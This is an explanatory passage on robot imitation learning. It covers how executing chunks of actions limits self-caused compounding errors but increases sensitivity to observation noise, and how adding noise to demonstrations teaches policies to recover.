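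A policy can do harm by reacting wrongly to its own small errors. While it carries out a chunk of actions, it doesn't react, and the system's stability shrinks the errors. In a simplified example, each wrong reaction makes an error five times larger, and the system then shrinks it to 0.8 of its size at every step. After an eight-step chunk, the error is 5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.84 of its original size, so it shrinks from one chunk to the next. If the policy reacted after every step, the error would grow fourfold each time.

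Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long chunks and using only the first action of each did not. The stability condition holds for an arm like this because the policy commands hand positions, and a fast low-level controller keeps the hand on course between commands. It does not hold for the HalfCheetah runner, where chunking ruined performance.

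When observations are corrupted, chunking lets one bad reading affect several actions. If the hand in the worked example plans eight moves from each reading, it covers 83% of the distance to the perceived target before its next reading. Fresh noise of 10 mm then leaves a typical error of 8.4 mm at the end of each chunk, compared with 3.3 mm when the hand uses a new reading at every step. The error from a lasting offset is still 10 mm. Chunking can therefore reduce the errors that a policy causes itself while making it more vulnerable to noise.

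A real robot may lose less than this if each chunk covers only a small part of the distance. Malili's policies took eight actions per reading, and even those trained without noise gave considerable weight to readings from two to five chunks earlier.

The extreme case is a robot that carries out a whole task without observations. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* took action sequences that had succeeded in simulation and replayed them on the real hand. The parts lined up in 3 of 60 attempts, compared with 52 of 60 when the policy used its sensors.

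### Teaching a policy to correct itself

For systems such as the runner, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations. They disturb the expert's movements but record the action the expert intended, so the data include recoveries from small errors. On HalfCheetah this worked about as well as DAgger, which needs the expert to correct the trained policy's own attempts. Imitating the disturbed actions instead led to very poor results.

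Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake (2019), in *Self-Supervised Correspondence in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, taught recovery without new demonstrations. They added noise of 1 mm and 1 degree to the recorded hand pose while keeping the commanded target fixed in space. If the altered reading puts the hand 1 mm too far left, the movement to the target shifts 1 mm to the right, so the policy learns to steer back. In a simulated reaching task with 200 demonstrations, the noise raised success from 5.6% to 95.6%. Without it, increasing the number of demonstrations from 30 to 200 left success at 5.6%.

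Which reading is made noisy therefore seems to matter a lot. Noise on the hand's pose taught those policies to correct their course, while noise on the object's position taught Malili's diffusion policies to rely on where the hand already was. Malili suggests testing whether noise on the hand's pose could undo that reliance. The noise would probably have to be larger than 1 mm, because the diffusion policies acted as if the hand's pose located the object to within about 7 mm, and an extra 1 mm of error would hardly make the pose less useful for that.
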